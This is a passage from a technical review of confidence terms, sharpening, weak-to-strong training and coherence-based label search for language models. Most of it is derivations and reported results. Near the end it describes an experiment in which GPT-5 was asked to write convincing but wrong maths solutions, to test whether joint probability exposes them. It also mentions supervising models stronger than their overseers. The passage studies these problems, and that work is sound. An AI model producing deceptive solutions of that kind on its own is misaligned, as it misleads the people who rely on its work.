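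The best weights also changed with model size. With κ = 0.3 and the anchor, one of four runs on the 7-billion-parameter version collapsed to 51.3% on facts. Halving κ or strengthening the anchor prevented collapse, though Dragonevskiy tried each change in only two runs.

Fry and colleagues ran a finer sweep, but on probes. In their objective, the reward for distance between a pair's activations resembles a confidence term, and the penalty on the midpoint resembles a coherence loss. They tried 11 values between 0 and 0.99 for the midpoint penalty's share of the total weight, then 11 more around the best one, but published only the best values and their accuracy.

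Those values vary too much to support a general rule. For probes on UnifiedQA's encoder, w = 0 and w = 0.98 gave the same 94.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages, accuracy was 78% at w = 0 and 52% at w = 0.98. For probes on the same model's decoder, the best w on BoolQ was 0.79.

Researchers have traced a tradeoff curve for hedging in language models, but they used labels and no coherence loss. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained separate models with different penalties for wrong answers, and the share of questions they answered with "I don't know" varied by 34 percentage points. When a single model received the penalty in its prompt, that share varied by only 8 points. Tracing such a curve reliably may therefore require training a separate model for each point.

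A model's confidence estimates can become more useful without becoming coherent. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou measured usefulness and coherence separately and found that step-by-step reasoning and training from human feedback had this effect.

### Why the plot needs accuracy

The p = q example shows that a curve of coherence against confidence can reveal little about how informative a probe is. The probe's overall probability of "Yes", the average of p and 1 − q, is 1/2 at every point on the curve, so the probe's answer gives no information about any question. Scoring the probe against labels would show that its answers get worse as confidence rises, because the Brier penalty on the two texts increases from 0.5 at p = 1/2 to 1 at p = 0.

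For a less limited model, the point that looks best on the plot, C = 0 and F = 0, is the least informative about accuracy, because every world lies there. If a higher λ moves a model towards that point, the plot shows an improvement on both axes whether or not the answers the model is approaching are accurate.

Qwen2.5-7B came close to that point before this training. Dragonevskiy measured its median incoherence at 0.0001. Its informativeness, which is 0 for a credence of 1/2 and 1 for certainty, was nearly 1 for most kinds of question. Yet on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, the median conflict across negations and question formats was 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum. These contradictions barely affected the overall median because the model was consistent on most other checks. SmolLM3-3B scored worse on both measures but was much more confident about real things than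 about invented ones, as a well-informed model should be.

The labels for this comparison also have to be separate from any used to choose λ, because if enough values are tried on a small labelled set, one will do well partly by luck. Fry and colleagues chose among 22 values using 600 questions from each dataset and reported accuracy on the other 400.

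## The weight at which wrong answers become certain

An anchor counteracts the confidence term by penalizing a model for moving its answers away from labels or from its own original beliefs. If the confidence weight λ is large enough, certainty still has a lower loss than an honest credence. Two calculations show how large λ has to be for two kinds of anchor. The first is only an illustration, while researchers in several fields have published versions of the second.

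### Each question has its own threshold

Take a yes-no question on which the evidence justifies a credence of a in the likelier answer, so that a is above 1/2. The model gives that answer a credence of p and the other answer 1 − p, which keeps the coherence loss at zero. With a squared anchor and the Brier version of entropy as the confidence term, the objective is

(p − a)² + λp(1 − p)

Training on labels produces this anchor. If the likelier answer is true in a share a of similar cases, the average Brier penalty is (p − a)² plus a constant. The best answer follows in three steps:

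1. The slope of the objective is 2(p − a) + λ(1 − 2p).
2. For small λ, the slope is zero at p = (2a − λ)/(2(1 − λ)). This is the same as p − 1/2 = (a − 1/2)/(1 − λ), so the confidence term stretches the distance from 1/2 by a factor of 1/(1 − λ).
3. The stretched credence reaches 1 at λ = 2(1 − a), and certainty is the cheapest answer from there on.

For an answer with a justified credence of a = 0.9, the model's credence reaches 1 at λ = 0.2. At that weight, its credence in an answer with a = 0.6 has risen only to 0.625, and it doesn't reach 1 until λ = 0.8. One in ten answers with a justified credence of 0.9 is false, and from λ = 0.2 onwards the model gives those false answers with certainty.

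Developers normally use one λ for all questions. If a is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the answers with a of at least 1 − λ/2 become certain, and they make up a share λ of the total. On average, λ/4 of these are false, so confident errors make up λ²/4 of all answers. At λ = 0.4, 40% of all answers are certain and 4% are confident errors. At λ = 1, every answer is certain and 25% are wrong.

A model that picks the likelier answer is wrong 25% of the time at every λ, because the stretching never moves a credence across 1/2. But without the confidence term, users can tell from the model's credences which answers to doubt.

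The threshold exists because the Brier penalty is finite even for a wrong answer given with complete certainty. A logarithmic penalty on labels is infinite for such an answer, so no finite λ makes complete certainty the best answer while some of the labels disagree. The credences can still come close to certainty. With a logarithmic penalty, an entropy term and λ = 1, a justified credence of 0.9 becomes 0.98 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.82.

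A coherence loss can avoid this conflict with the anchor. Dragonevskiy extends the theorem of Predd and colleagues to partial sets of checks, showing that moving incoherent credences to the nearest point that passes the chosen checks lowers the total Brier penalty in every world. The confidence term, by contrast, moves every justified credence except 1/2 and 1.

### Sharpening the original beliefs

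The second calculation uses the model's original beliefs as the anchor. Let p₀ be the original distribution over worlds and q the distribution after training. The objective is

KL(q‖p₀) + λH(q)

where the first term is the KL divergence of q from p₀ and H is entropy, here with natural logarithms.

1. Written out as sums over worlds, the objective is (1 − λ)Σ q ln q − Σ q ln p₀.
2. For λ below 1, dividing by 1 − λ turns this into the KL divergence of q from a distribution proportional to p₀ raised to the power 1/(1 − λ), plus a constant.
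3. A KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so the best q is proportional to p₀^(1/(1 − λ)).
4. At λ = 1 only −Σ q ln p₀ is left, and it is lowest when all the weight is on the likeliest world. The same holds for any larger λ.

Suppose the original beliefs are 0.40 for the true world and 0.45 and 0.15 for two false ones.

| λ | Exponent | True world | Likeliest false world | Other false world |
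|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.416 | 0.526 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.356 | 0.641 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.235 | 0.765 | less than 0.001 |
| 1 | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Mild sharpening moves probability mostly away from the least likely world, and the true world gains some of it. Once that probability is gone, further sharpening can only move probability from the true world to the most likely one. The true world's probability peaks near λ = 0.48 and falls below its starting value at about λ = 0.69.

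Samdani, Chang and Roth (2012), in *Unified Expectation Maximization*, derived the same formula for expectation maximization, a method that alternates between guessing hidden labels and refitting a model to the guesses. Their parameter γ equals 1 − λ. At γ = 1 the method keeps the model's full distribution over labels, and at γ = 0 it picks only the most likely labelling. Users can also impose logical rules, written as linear constraints that q must satisfy on average. In experiments on tagging parts of speech, aligning translated words and extracting information, an intermediate γ often worked best.

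The formula also describes training a language model on its own confidence. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) consider giving a model more reward for responses to which it originally assigned higher probability, with a penalty of β times the KL divergence from its original distribution. The best distribution raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β, which matches the table if λ = 1/(1 + β). Rewarding entropy has the opposite effect. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) shows that the most uncertain distribution within a fixed KL distance of the original raises its probabilities to a power of at most 1.

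### When more sharpening starts to hurt

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, work out when a higher exponent increases the chance of a correct response. If P is that chance and α the exponent, then

dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ

where δ is the average log-probability that the original model gives to correct responses, minus the average for incorrect ones. Both averages use the sharpened distribution, so δ changes as α rises. For very large α, it approaches the difference between the likeliest correct response and the likeliest incorrect one.

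In the three-world example, δ starts at about 0.16, because the true world is likelier than the two false ones are on average. It ends at about −0.12, because the true world is less likely than the likeliest false one. Sharpening therefore helps at first and hurts later, which is one of Xiao and colleagues' four cases. In another, the order is reversed. With only two possible responses, δ never changes, so sharpening either helps throughout or hurts throughout.

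Unlike sharpening over answers, sharpening over whole texts can change a language model's most probable answer, because many different texts can reach the same answer. Suppose ten texts, each with a probability of 0.05, reach the answer 42, and one text with a probability of 0.2 reaches 41. The original model gives 42 a total probability of 0.5, against 0.2 for 41. Squaring the probability of each text gives 42 a total of 0.025 and 41 a total of 0.04, so 41 becomes the more probable answer.

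Xiao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20 maths problems with exponents from 1 to 16. Accuracy peaked at an exponent of 16 on one problem and reached 100% at 2 on another. With the best single exponent they tried, 2, average accuracy was 13 percentage points lower than with the best exponent for each problem. With an exponent of 4, a common default, it was 17 points lower.

Averages over many problems hide most of this variation. In *PowerFlow* (2026), a smaller model scored 34.08 with an exponent of 2, 34.30 with 4 and 33.64 with 6. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) reports fairly stable accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems for exponents of 2 and above. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) concludes that an intermediate exponent is probably best, since the most likely response is not always the best one. An exponent of 4 corresponds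 to λ = 0.75, but the published accuracies for sampled answers are weak evidence of how many errors become certain.

### Calibration decides how many errors become certain

A model is *calibrated* when its credences match how often it is right, so 80% of the statements it gives a credence of 0.8 are true. If the three-world beliefs come from a calibrated model, its most probable world is the true one in 45% of such cases. An answer drawn at random from the original beliefs is right 38.5% of the time. Strong sharpening raises this to 45% because the model then always answers with its most probable world, but it also makes the model certain of a false world in the other 55% of cases.

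This helps explain why sharpening looks so good on reasoning benchmarks, which usually measure the accuracy of sampled answers and not credences. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, sampling with an exponent of 4 raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 500 maths problems from 49.6% to 74.8%.

Calibration also affects the thresholds in the first calculation. With enough labels, the anchor pulls each credence towards the real frequency. If developers instead anchor to the model's own beliefs, a is only the model's original credence. The next table compares a calibrated model with an overconfident one whose accuracy is only half as far above 50% as its credences are. For example, the overconfident model's answers at 0.9 are right 70% of the time. Both models have original credences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

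| λ | Original credences that become certain | Certain answers | Confident errors, calibrated model | Confident errors, overconfident model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 and above | 20% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 and above | 40% | 4% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 and above | 80% | 16% | 28% |
| 1 | All | 100% | 25% | 37.5% |

A small λ is fairly safe for the calibrated model, because the first answers to become certain are the ones most likely to be right. The overconfident model has no such safe range, because its confident errors grow roughly in proportion to λ from the start.

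Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "sharpening" for this kind of training in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They acknowledge that their framework assumes the most likely response is a useful one, and they found some support for that assumption. Across many combinations of seven models and six tasks, sampling 50 responses and keeping the one to which the model assigned the highest probability often beat ordinary decoding, which picks the most likely next token at each step. On competition maths, correct responses from Phi-3.5-Mini tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

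The assumption can fail on individual questions even when it holds on average. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 maths problems, giving higher rewards to responses that the model found likelier per token. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the answer the model already favoured, whether right or wrong. On the other three, the favoured answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sampled response with the highest reward was usually correct.

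One remedy is to sharpen less where the model is unsure. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, do this when training a small model to imitate a larger one. They split the KL divergence into a term for matching the larger model, weighted by w, and a term for the small model's entropy, weighted by 1 − w. The best distribution raises the larger model's probabilities to the power w/(1 − w). They set w to 1 minus the larger model's entropy, measured as a fraction of its maximum, so the exponent is above 1 only when that fraction is below one half.

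On a yes-no question, the rule would turn a probability of 0.95 into 0.999 and 0.6 into 0.503. In three pairs of models, it produced responses that overlapped more with reference answers than equal weights did, raising average scores by 1.1 to 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. The rule would protect a calibrated model from most confident errors, but it would sharpen an overconfident model's false answers most, because those have the lowest entropy.

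Xiao and colleagues choose each question's exponent differently, raising it when the responses the model gives higher probability also have final answers that agree with other samples. The method raised accuracy on the 500 maths problems from 74.8% to 81.4%, but it also returns the most common answer, so voting may explain part of the gain. Agreement is only a proxy for correctness, so if the model usually makes the same mistake, the rule raises the exponent on that mistake.

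Both calculations also assume a fixed anchor. If each round of training instead uses the previous round's result as its anchor, the exponents multiply. At λ = 0.2, one round raises the original probabilities to the power 1.25, and ten rounds raise them to the power 9.3, as a single round at λ = 0.89 would. In the three-world example, the true world's probability falls to 0.25. He et al. prove a similar convergence to certainty for rewards based on a majority vote.

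Tomihari and Sato's training objective corresponds to λ = 1 when it has no KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning based on sharpening alone was highly unstable, although sampling from a sharpened distribution could compete with training on rewards for correct answers.

### When strong answers correct a weak one

So far, sharpening has followed whatever the model already favoured. Coherence links can change the favourite before sharpening makes it certain. Suppose Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cara, and the model gives these credences:

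| Statement | Original credence | Nearest coherent credence |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is taller than Ben | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Ben is taller than Cara | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Ann is taller than Cara | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Given the first two credences, the third must be at least 0.90 to be coherent, but it is originally 0.45 too low. The nearest coherent credences, by squared distance, divide this shortfall equally among the three statements. This raises the third credence above 1/2 and keeps the other two above 1/2. Only one distribution over height orders gives the corrected credences, with probability 0.6 on the true order and 0.2 on each of two others. Sharpening at λ = 0.5 then raises the probability of the true order to 0.82.

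The correction can fail if the confidence term acts first. Sharpening each statement separately with a large λ turns the credences into 1, 1 and 0. The nearest coherent credences are then 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which put equal weight on three different orders. The model could have used the large difference between 0.95 and 0.45 to determine which statements to trust, but sharpening removed that information.

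The same links can spread an error. If Cara is the tallest and Ben the shortest, the model was right to doubt that Ann is taller than Cara, but one of its two strong credences is wrong. The correction replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Links therefore help when strongly held statements are more reliable than weakly held ones, which again depends on calibration. Links also weaken over long arguments. Dragonevskiy's bound on chains of inference allows each step to add the doubt of every premise it uses. If the starting statement and one new premise at each step all have credences of 0.95, then after ten steps the conclusion needs a credence of only 0.45 to be coherent with them.

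Dragonevskiy tested corrections of this kind on pairs of statements, without training the model further. For statements paired with their negations, moving the credences of Qwen2.5-1.5B to the nearest coherent values raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%. For statements paired with rewordings, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 46.8%. When two answers conflict, this correction keeps the one whose credence is further from 1/2. The more confident answer was apparently more often correct for negations, but not for rewordings.

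## Anchoring to weak labels or to the pretrained model's predictions

When nobody can supply correct labels, the anchor contains errors. Researchers have tried anchoring language models to labels from a weaker model and to the model's own predictions before fine-tuning. In both cases, a confidence term helps only if the model departs from the anchor mainly where the anchor is wrong.

### Weak labels and the confidence loss

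People may one day have to train models that are more capable than they are. To study that problem, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let small models stand in for the human supervisors. Their procedure, *weak-to-strong training*, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for half of a dataset.
2. Use the supervisor's predicted probabilities for the other half as weak labels, and fine-tune a large model, the student, on them.
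3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, which shows how well the student could have done.

The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, the student's gain over its supervisor divided by the gain it would have made with correct labels. If the supervisor gets 65% of questions right, the student 78%, and the same model trained on correct labels 93%, the student has recovered 46% of the gap.

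A student trained only on weak labels may learn to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore added a confidence term:

(1 − α) × CE(f, weak label) + α × CE(f, hardened prediction)

Here f is the student's credence in "yes". CE is cross-entropy, the average logarithmic penalty f would receive if "yes" were true as often as its second argument indicates. The hardened prediction is 1 if f exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. It is a *pseudo-label*, a model's own prediction used as if it were a correct label.

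The weight α rose steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, then stayed at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Burns and colleagues reset the threshold for each batch of examples so that exactly half of the student's credences lay above it, because their datasets contained equal numbers of true and false answers. This rule made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but it helped considerably in a few cases.

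The two terms combine into one cross-entropy whose target is (1 − α) times the weak label plus α times the hardened prediction. The loss is lowest when f equals that target. The table gives the target for two weak labels, depending on the student's hardened prediction.

| α | Weak label 0.1, student favours "yes" | Weak label 0.1, student favours "no" | Weak label 0.4, student favours "yes" | Weak label 0.4, student favours "no" |
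|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.025 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Suppose the threshold is 1/2 and the student can fit each question separately. At α = 0.2, if the student predicts "yes" and the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, the student's probability of "yes" moves towards 0.28. When it falls below 1/2, the hardened prediction flips to 0, and the probability ends at 0.08. At this α, the student can keep its answer only if the weak label gives that answer a probability above 0.375. Above α = 0.5, it can keep its answer whatever the weak label is, so the outcome depends on which answer it predicted when α reached that level. Raising α slowly presumably gives the student time to learn the task from the weak labels first.

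This loss pushes predictions toward 0 or 1 less strongly than an entropy penalty with a large weight. The target reaches 0 or 1 only if the weak label does, so if the weak label is 0.1 and the student wrongly favors the other class, its prediction ends at 0.775 rather than 1.

### What the confidence loss achieved in 2023

Burns and colleagues tested the loss on 22 standard language tasks converted to yes-no questions. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, GPT-4, the loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than training on weak labels alone, and it lowered accuracy on some datasets. Other methods worked best on chess puzzles and on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

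With the confidence loss, the student agreed with its supervisor less often, and most of the drop came on questions the supervisor had got wrong. The student was also less prone to picking up the supervisor's errors late in training. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, stopping training at the best point, as judged by correct labels, raised the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points under ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

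How well this applies to human supervisors depends on the kind of mistakes they make. In a simplified experiment with linear probes, Burns and colleagues compared two sets of weak labels with the same accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but improved little when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly. They expect future models to be good at imitating people, which would make human errors easier to reproduce. In their early tests, however, the confidence loss could help even when errors were easy to imitate.

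They also tried two of the simpler confidence terms, the entropy penalty and the squared distance from 1/2. Both helped in early tests with probes but generally did worse than hardened predictions when the whole model was fine-tuned. Both also gave poor results when one answer was much more common than the other. A coherence loss, which penalized the student for giving different answers to a question and a rewording of it, did not improve accuracy on the datasets they tried.

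### A smaller weight and a reversed loss

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, lowered α to 0.2. They trained on only 16 examples at a time, which makes a threshold based on the batch erratic, and they wanted the weak labels to dominate. The main change they studied was to the anchor. If w is the weak label, ordinary cross-entropy is −w ln f − (1 − w) ln(1 − f), and their reverse cross-entropy swaps the two:

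−f ln w − (1 − f) ln(1 − w)

They argue that ordinary cross-entropy makes the student copy all of the supervisor's probabilities, including unreliable ones, while reverse cross-entropy makes it focus on the answers the supervisor is confident about.

The formula also shows that reverse cross-entropy itself rewards confidence. It is linear in f, so its minimum is at f = 1 whenever w is above 1/2, even for a weak label of 0.51. It equals the KL divergence of f from w plus the entropy of f, which is the sharpening objective from the previous section with λ = 1 and the weak label as the anchor. The combined loss therefore rewards confidence more strongly than an α of 0.2 suggests. Much of that reward is for confidence in the supervisor's preferred answer, whereas hardened predictions reward confidence in the student's.

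In small experiments, Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to predict which of two responses is more harmless or more helpful. Reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 comparisons. Adding the confidence loss with α = 0.2 slightly improved results further on the harmlessness data, and the reverse version again did better than the ordinary one. With Pythia models, reverse losses won only 7 of 12 comparisons, possibly because the Pythia supervisors made fewer errors. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse losses may amplify extreme label noise, as one would expect from the straight line.

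### Choosing when to use the weak label

A single α applies equally to every question, although the student knows some answers better than others. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) instead trains the student to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

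They compared this with the 2023 confidence loss and with an adaptive loss that Guo and others proposed for image models in 2024. The adaptive loss adjusts according to the difference between a soft label (a probability) and a hard one. The student was Qwen-14B. Each cell gives the gap recovered with GPT-2 as the supervisor, then with the more capable Qwen-1.8B. A negative number means the student did worse than its supervisor.

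| Training method | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (yes-no questions on a text) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 46%, 45% | 4%, 18% | 21%, 21% |
| Confidence loss | 61%, 59% | −11%, 33% | 27%, 21% |
| Adaptive loss | 32%, 60% | −8%, 26% | 3%, 9% |
| Selective labels | 65%, 71% | 15%, 41% | 35%, 45% |

The confidence loss helped much less reliably here than the 2023 median suggests. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student's accuracy was 62.2%, compared with 64.9% for the supervisor and 65.9% for a student trained on weak labels alone. The adaptive loss did worse than weak labels alone in four of the six cases.

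Selective labels did best throughout, but the comparison is not quite fair because the student learned to judge its own knowledge from correctly labelled questions in another dataset, ARC. In Lang and colleagues' control, the student also learned from those questions but still trained on every weak label. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, the control produced about three quarters of the improvement on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA.

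The student's ability to predict which questions it will get right also has to carry over to new kinds of question. After training on ARC, when given one question it would get right and one it would get wrong, the student ranked the first higher 89% of the time on SciQ and 79% on BoolQ. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it did so 48% of the time, no better than chance. For maths, the method would therefore choose more or less at random which weak labels to replace with the student's own answers.

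### Labels that predict one another

The second anchor needs no supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced *internal coherence maximization*, which searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds predictable from one another. The score for a set of labels is

μ × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where μ is a weight that the paper calls α. To measure the first part, called *mutual predictability*, the method puts the other labelled examples in the model's prompt and reads off the probability of the remaining label.

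Here the confidence-like term has a useless solution, whereas in contrast-consistent search the logical term does. If every example in the prompt is labelled "true", the model predicts "true" for the next one, so giving every example the same label makes each label highly predictable. The logic term blocks this solution by counting a contradiction whenever "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" have the same label, or when two different answers to a maths problem are both marked correct.

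The paper gives an example with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Labelling them false, true, false, true is logically consistent, and so is the opposite labelling. But the model can predict the first labelling better because it has learned what "harmless" means. Contrast-consistent search lacks this way of determining which end of its scale means "true".

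Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favouring unlabelled ones that have a logical link to a labelled one. An example that already has a label can come up again, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others.
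4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples involved and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Accept the change if the total score rises. If it falls by an amount d, accept the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

Occasionally accepting a worse score helps the search avoid getting stuck. The final labels then serve as training data or as examples in a prompt.

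The weight μ starts at 50, so contradictions have very little effect on the score. By the paper's formula, each contradictory pair counts twice and lowers the score by 2 points. Raising the probability of a single label from 0.50 to 0.52 adds about the same amount. The paper reports that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, which is why step 4 repairs them separately.

A large μ usually gave better labels, but when it made the search reject too many changes, the researchers lowered it to 20 or 30. After 1,000 steps, when T is about 1.3, a change that lowers the summed log-probability by 0.1 has a 2% chance of acceptance at μ = 50 and a 21% chance at μ = 20. The researchers chose between these values by watching the speed of the search, without using labelled data.

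### Results, and poems about the sun

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels they found. The tasks were checking solutions to GSM8K problems, spotting common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses in Alpaca, and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on labels from each source, except that the last column gives the accuracy of probes.

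| Task | Internal coherence maximization | Human-provided labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | Not tested |

The second column is for correct labels, except on Alpaca, where it is for individual crowd workers' judgements. On the gender task, people got only about 60% right, so their labels would have been a poor guide for a model that could reach 80%.

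Removing the logic checks made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label for everything. Starting from eight wrong labels instead of random ones also caused only a moderate drop on TruthfulQA. In another test, the researchers added random errors to correct labels until they were only as accurate as the method's labels. The method's labels still worked better as examples in a prompt. The researchers suspect that these labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely.

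They also used a faster version to train a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. They started with 5,000 unlabelled comparisons and the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The faster version repeatedly fine-tunes the model on part of the data and relabels the rest. When labels conflict, it keeps the one with the highest probability and changes the others to match, so it relies on high-probability labels being correct more often than low-probability ones.

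The resulting reward model was less accurate on average than one trained on the same number of high-quality human labels, and the gap was large on two difficult sets of questions about chat and maths. Even so, an assistant trained with it scored about as well overall as one trained with the human-labelled reward model, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored both assistants.

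The method failed when the researchers tested it on an arbitrary preference. They built pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, defined that poem as the better one, and asked the model which was better. Accuracy was no higher than chance. Mutual predictability can only bring out concepts that the model already associates with the question, and the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Canavan and colleagues' tests with political leaning and toxicity suggest that a more prominent concept can also displace the desired one when the model has learned both.

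### Why might predictable labels be true?

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of such methods. It defines "coherence" as the logarithm of the joint probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers. This equals the sum of the log probabilities of each answer given the ones before it. With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, the sum is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the answers in a code designed for that model, so the set of answers with the highest joint probability is the most compressible.

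Qiu and colleagues search for it by repeatedly picking a question and sampling a new answer to it, given the current answers to the others. In the long run, each set of answers appears with a frequency proportional to its joint probability raised to a chosen power β. This is the sharpening formula from the previous section, with λ = 1 − 1/β and sets of answers in place of worlds. With only two questions, the procedure is the same as a debate in which two copies of a model keep revising their arguments in response to each other.

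Internal coherence maximization is closely related to maximizing joint probability, but not equivalent to it. It predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones, which can make the reasoning circular. Suppose two questions always have the same answer, and the model gives probability 0.9 to both being false and 0.1 to both being true. Given either answer, the other is certain, so both sets of answers get the best possible mutual predictability. Joint probability favours "both false", which takes 0.15 bits to encode, against 3.32 for "both true". Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to agree when there are many weakly related questions and seeing a few more answers hardly changes the predictions. Their analysis leaves out the method's count of contradictions.

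The most compressible answers need not be the most accurate. In their example, a model predicts which sauce somebody uses on burgers and on fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3, and the remaining 0.7 is divided equally among the four combinations of mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most compressible answer. But if the probabilities are right, it gets an average of 0.6 answers out of two correct, while mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries gets 0.7. Maximizing joint probability gives the best chance of getting every answer right, but it may not maximize the average number of right answers.

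The theory's guarantees of accuracy are for a method that also has labels. It chooses the answers that best fit N correct labels, minus a penalty that grows with description length. If the true answers take B bits to describe under the model, then, except with probability δ, the share of wrong answers is at most

√[(4B + 2.9 + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

For 1,000 questions whose true answers take 0.1 bits each, B is 100. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy with a 5% risk of failure then requires about 41,000 labels, far more than the number of questions.

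Qiu and colleagues' main theorem is that, among penalties of this kind, the lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model used to measure description length has the distribution closest, in KL divergence, to the one that generated the true answers. A pretrained language model is the best available approximation. The theorem holds when log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length, so for a description length of 100 bits, δ has to be far below 2⁻¹⁰⁰. They point out that a method with the best lower bound may still do worse than others on typical problems, and they have not compared theirs with alternatives such as an entropy penalty.

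Internal coherence maximization uses no labels for its task, so these results do not cover it directly. Qiu and colleagues try to extend them to it by arguing that the pretrained model has already absorbed the relevant labels from its training data. They conjecture that maximizing joint probability under that model is then equivalent to the objective with labels, provided the number of unlabelled questions is right. They acknowledge that their argument for this conjecture is heuristic.

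They also say that success requires the true set of answers to have a higher joint probability than a set drawn from the model typically has. This condition isn't sufficient, because maximizing joint probability selects the most probable set of answers, which may not be the true one. In the earlier three-world example, the true world has a probability of 0.40 and meets the condition, since it takes 1.32 bits and the average is 1.46. But maximizing joint probability would select a false world, which has a probability of 0.45.

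### Keeping the search near its starting point

The experiments so far are small. Qiu and colleagues ran their search on sets of 100 GSM8K problems with Llama-3.2-1B, and average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires labels. On problems outside the search, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

Another experiment suggests that joint probability can reveal errors that a model misses when it scores answers separately. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to difficult maths problems and, on request, convincing but wrong ones. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But placing related solutions together raised the probability of the honest ones more than that of the deceptive ones. GPT-5 was told to write the deceptive solutions, so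 the result may not extend to errors that arise in training.

Optimizing too strongly for joint probability had odd results. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones for 2,048 rounds, each time seeing its other answers. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and an explanation of photosynthesis came to include the phrase "sacred invitation". A uniform style makes answers easier to predict from one another, whatever their content. Qiu and colleagues describe this set-up as lightly cherry-picked, and two other set-ups gave similar but less consistent results.

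On the maths problems, early runs sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers that were highly predictable but often wrong. To address this, Qiu and colleagues drew each new answer from an equal mixture of two distributions, one based on the current answers and the other on the context at the start of the search. The mixture ties the search to the model's original predictions, much as a KL penalty would. It made collapse less common and the runs more alike, but average accuracy still peaked around round 20.

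## Entropy minimization and confirmation bias in semi-supervised learning

Collapse onto predictable but wrong answers is an old problem in image classification. Researchers in that field developed the confidence term for *semi-supervised learning*, in which a model learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The labels help keep the model's predictions correct. Researchers usually make the unlabelled set by hiding known labels, so they can measure how often a model becomes confident in a wrong answer.

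### Boundaries through empty regions

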